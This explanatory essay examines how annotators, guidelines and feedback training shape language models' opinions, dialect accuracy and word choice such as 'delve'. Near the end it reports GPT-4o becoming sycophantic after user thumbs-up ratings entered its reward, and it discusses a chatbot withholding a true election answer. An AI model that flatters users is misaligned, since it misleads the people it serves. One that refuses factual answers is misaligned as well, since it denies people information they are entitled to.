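Opinion polls offer a more systematic test. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research polls to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, and compared the probabilities each model assigned to the options with the answers of 60 groups of Americans.

Their similarity score accounts for how far apart answers are, with 1 meaning a perfect match. Suppose 40% of a group answers "a great deal", 30% "a fair amount", 20% "not much" and 10% "not at all", while a model always picks "a great deal". To match the model, 30% of people would have to move one step, 20% two steps and 10% three, an average of one step across the whole group. The largest possible average is three steps, so the score is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67.

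The table compares davinci, an OpenAI model trained only to predict text, with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had also trained with human feedback.

| Group of Americans | davinci | text-davinci-003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 | −0.090 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | −0.057 |
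| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | −0.109 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | −0.069 |

The later model is less like every group in the table than the earlier one, though it moved away from liberals and high earners the least. This result is often wrongly summarised as a move towards liberal, wealthy and educated people. The later model typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer, and no group of real people is that uniform. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%, which exaggerates his support among Democrats.

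Feedback training can produce this kind of certainty from a divided crowd. In Ouyang and colleagues' method, the model earns the reward model's score r for an answer, minus a penalty for drifting from the way it wrote before:

r − β ln(p_new / p_old)

Here p_old and p_new are the probabilities of writing that answer before and after reinforcement learning, and β was 0.02. If training fully achieved this goal, it would multiply the model's odds of writing A instead of B by exp((r_A − r_B)/β). A 60–40 vote for A gives a score gap of 0.41, which would multiply the odds by several hundred million. Even a 52–48 vote, with a gap of 0.08, would multiply them by about 55. Real training stops well short of this, and the researchers also mixed in ordinary text to limit how much the model changed, but a narrow majority among annotators can still become an almost fixed opinion in a chatbot.

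Santurkar and colleagues noticed that the groups whose views OpenAI's tuned models matched best, such as liberal, well-off graduates, resembled the InstructGPT contractors in some ways. All the models matched Americans over 65 poorly, and no one that old had answered OpenAI's survey of the contractors. But they warn that OpenAI hasn't disclosed the data or annotators behind its commercial models, so the resemblance doesn't show where the models' opinions came from.

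The match between the annotators and the models' opinions is also weaker than it looks. The published survey results don't cover politics or income, and only three of the 18 people who gave a nationality were American. Muslims were among the religious groups that the tuned OpenAI models matched less well, although four of the 18 came from Bangladesh, where most people are Muslim. AI21's model trained on human feedback stayed close to the untuned ones. The evidence is about the models' opinions and shows only a resemblance to the annotators.

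### Countries and dialects

Comparing a model before and after each stage of training gives better evidence of what causes its preferences. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) did this in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* with nine open models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families. Some had only been trained to predict text, others had also been trained on example answers, and the finished chatbots had gone through preference training as well.

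In one test, models read transcripts of a game in which one player gives hints and the other guesses a secret word. Each transcript stopped just before the right guess, and the model had to supply it. Before training on example answers, the models got about 5% or 8% right, depending on the model family, for American, Indian and Nigerian players alike. Training raised one Mistral model's accuracy by 29.3 percentage points for American players, 20.3 for Nigerians and 15.2 for Indians. Across the models, the gap between dialects grew from about one point to as much as 17.

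Preference training then changed much less, so most of the gap had opened before it began. Three of the four finished chatbots were also trained on GPT-4's preferences rather than people's. The fourth, Llama 2 Chat, was trained on human choices, but Meta hadn't released the version from just before that stage. The study separates the stages of training well, but it can't isolate the effect of human annotators at any of them.

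Training also shifted the chatbots' answers to 245 survey questions that people in seven countries had answered. All four chatbots moved closer to American opinion relative to opinion in Jordan, China and Nigeria. Their relative closeness to opinion in Brazil, Germany and Australia stayed about the same.

The researchers also examined the reward model for a chatbot called Starling. It gave higher scores to a chatbot that claimed to be from an English-speaking Western country than to one that claimed to be from the Middle East or Africa. On 554 opinionated questions about countries, taken from Reddit, it rated 99.4% of other countries more negatively than the United States on average. Yet the chatbot trained with this reward model didn't seem to pick up the bias. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the chatbot writes, and perhaps few of the training prompts invited such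 comparisons. So a preference found in the annotators' data or in a reward model won't necessarily show up in the chatbot people use.

### What newer models have in common

More recent comparisons find that models agree with each other more than people do. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, tested 25 models on social advice. They turned statements from psychological questionnaires into 2,262 two-option dilemmas, such as whether an upset person should try to see the other side. For each dilemma, ten people chose the option they thought better. The models answered each dilemma 20 times in their own words, but had to recommend one of the two options.

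Where the ten people were evenly split, a typical model gave the same advice more than 90% of the time. Models from different companies also tended to agree with each other. When the researchers took one answer from each of ten models, at least 83% of the answers agreed on average, however divided the people were. That is well above the average majority of about 62% that ten coin flips would produce. Where people largely agreed, some of the leading models still recommended the opposite course in 15–20% of cases. One common pattern was to encourage people to express their emotions when the human participants favoured composure.

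The 21 models that Zhang, Milli and colleagues tested for Meta's Community Alignment project similarly converged on secular, self-expressive values. Both studies examined finished models whose annotators are mostly unknown, so neither isolates the annotators' effect. Any one company's crowd is also hard to credit for the convergence. The companies might all hire similar people, but they also train on much of the same text, write similar guidelines and sometimes learn from each other's models. PRISM showed that a narrow range of answers can also limit what a model learns, however varied its annotators are.

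### Did African annotators teach ChatGPT to "delve"?

Annotators' influence on a model is easier to trace in its word choice than in its political leanings. In 2024, readers noticed how often ChatGPT wrote "delve". That April, the journalist Alex Hern argued in *The Guardian* that the chatbot had picked up its annotators' English. AI companies outsource a lot of annotation to English-speaking African countries, and "delve" is much more common in Nigerian business English than in British or American English.

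Workers who wrote example answers could have passed on their vocabulary directly, including "delve". Workers who only chose between answers could have promoted the word if the model already used it sometimes and they tended to prefer answers that contained it.

Most of the linguistic evidence comes from Juzek and Ward. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) identified 21 words whose rise in scientific abstracts was probably due to AI writing. It found no evidence that the models' design or training text explained the overuse, and a comparison of models was consistent with human feedback playing a part. But participants in a small online study seemed to react differently to "delve" than to the other words, so the most famous example may not be typical.

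Their follow-up, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), makes a stronger case about feedback in general. Juzek and Ward looked for words that Meta's Llama probably overused because of feedback training. They then imitated the annotation process with human participants, who systematically preferred versions of a text containing some of these words.

So people's choices can plausibly push a model towards particular words. But Hern's claim also requires African annotators to have done a large share of the relevant work for OpenAI, and to have liked "delve" more than other annotators would have. Experiments on Llama can't establish either. The InstructGPT survey is weak evidence against the first, since only one of the 18 people who gave a nationality was African (Zimbabwean). ChatGPT came later, and its annotators may have been a very different group.

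A simpler explanation is that hurried readers, whattheir dialect, might find an answer slightly more polished if it "delves into" a subject. By the formula above, a 52–48 preference could make a rare word common. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could show annotators in Nigeria, the Philippines and the United States the same pairs of texts, with and without the word, and train a copy of one model on each group's choices.

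### Other sources of a model's values

Annotators' choices are one of several influences on a trained model, and some of the others come earlier. Xu, Santosh and Plank think that pretraining text, which a model is trained on before anyone rates its answers, probably affects its ideological leanings even more than preference data does. Anthropic's early work gives this some support, since gender bias in its models trained with feedback was very strongly correlated with the bias in the models they started from. In Santurkar and colleagues' study, untuned models from two companies also resembled much the same groups of Americans, presumably because they had been trained on similar parts of the internet. But the tuned OpenAI models no longer resembled those groups, so pretraining does not determine everything.

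Written guidelines can change what the same annotators choose. OpenAI told its contractors to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness while collecting InstructGPT's training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The model usually did as users asked, and when they requested toxic text, it wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 did. The contractors were following OpenAI's priorities, so this behavior shouldn't be read as their own view of toxic text. The request for warm replies in Project Lily's guide gives the company similar influence over tone.

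After the annotators finish, the company still influences whose preferences the model learns by deciding which data to keep and how much weight to give each reward. For example, GPT-4o became sycophantic after OpenAI added users' thumbs-up ratings to the reward.

AI feedback makes the influences harder to separate. Three of the four chatbots that Ryan and colleagues studied were trained on GPT-4's preferences, and their developers hired no annotators for those comparisons. But GPT-4's preferences may partly come from people OpenAI hired, so a contractor's preference could reach another company's model, mixed with everything else that shaped GPT-4.

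A clean test would change only the annotators and keep the starting model, prompts, answers, guidelines and amount of training the same. InstructGPT's five-group experiment came close for reward models, but all five groups were drawn from one screened team. Sana and colleagues went further by training chatbots on the choices of different lottery panels, although the models for smaller panels also made more passes over their data.

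### What the annotators are there to do

Whether annotators ought to resemble the public depends on why a developer consults them, so even a perfect measurement of their influence wouldn't settle the question. Steve Coyne of the University of Toronto argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that developers tend to mix up three purposes. Annotators may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, supply evidence, or exercise authority. The table separates evidence about facts from evidence about a community's opinions because they call for different people.

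| Annotators' role | Whom to recruit | What a disagreement means |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgment | People who judge as the designers would | Someone has misread what the designers want |
| Give evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge or experience | Someone is probably wrong |
| Give evidence about a community's views | A cross-section of the community, or people who know it well | The community is divided |
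| Exercise authority | A random, representative group | The group needs a fair way to settle it |

Coyne classes InstructGPT as mainly extension, which makes sense of its 75% agreement test. If the contractors' job was to apply the researchers' judgment thousands of times, a representative crowd would have done it worse. The main question is then whether OpenAI's researchers should have set the standard, not whether the contractors resembled the public. Coyne sees a case for letting them set it on style, because a company has a legitimate interest in the tone of its product. This also keeps responsibility with the company, which can't blame the crowd for a harmful answer.

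Coyne reads Anthropic's early project as a search for evidence, because its researchers let workers rely on their own judgment and hoped for the wisdom of the crowd. If the evidence is about what Americans find offensive, the crowd should resemble the American population, as in an opinion poll. In that case, it is a serious flaw that 20 people supplied most of the data.

The people most likely to notice a harm may be few. Suppose only members of a group that makes up 2% of the public would see why an answer could hurt them. Five annotators drawn at random from the public would have less than a 10% chance of including any of them. A developer looking for such harms should deliberately recruit more people from small groups, even though this makes the crowd less representative.

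Authority has the hardest conditions to meet. Even a randomly selected panel that matches the census exactly has no authority unless the developer agrees to be bound by its answers. One objection is that people can't have authority over the company that employs them. Coyne replies that governments create independent agencies and accept their decisions. But laws often protect such agencies, whereas many annotators work on projects that a client can close overnight. A company would need to give annotators much firmer guarantees than current contracts do.

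It is also unclear how far this authority should reach. Coyne would let a representative panel decide whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to answer, arguing that a refusal raises questions of democratic legitimacy even though the answer is a fact. The panel might then vote for a chatbot that withholds a true answer. Someone who thinks accuracy should come first would limit the panel to questions without a factual answer.

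Mixing the roles can defeat the purpose of each. OpenAI asked applicants which cultural groups they could judge for, which suggests that it wanted knowledge its researchers lacked. But it also favoured applicants who agreed with those researchers, and these applicants may have had the least to add. Coyne worries more about responsibility, because a company could screen annotators for agreement, correct them in a chat room and then tell the public that ordinary people had chosen the model's values.

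The same distinctions apply when an AI model compares the answers. In constitutional AI, a form of AI feedback, the developer usually writes the principles, so the model extends the developer's judgment. However, how the model interprets words like "harmful" depends largely on its pretraining text. In a variation called collective constitutional AI, an outside group chosen to represent the public selects the principles instead. Its members might never compare two answers, but each principle they choose could affect many thousands of the model's judgments.
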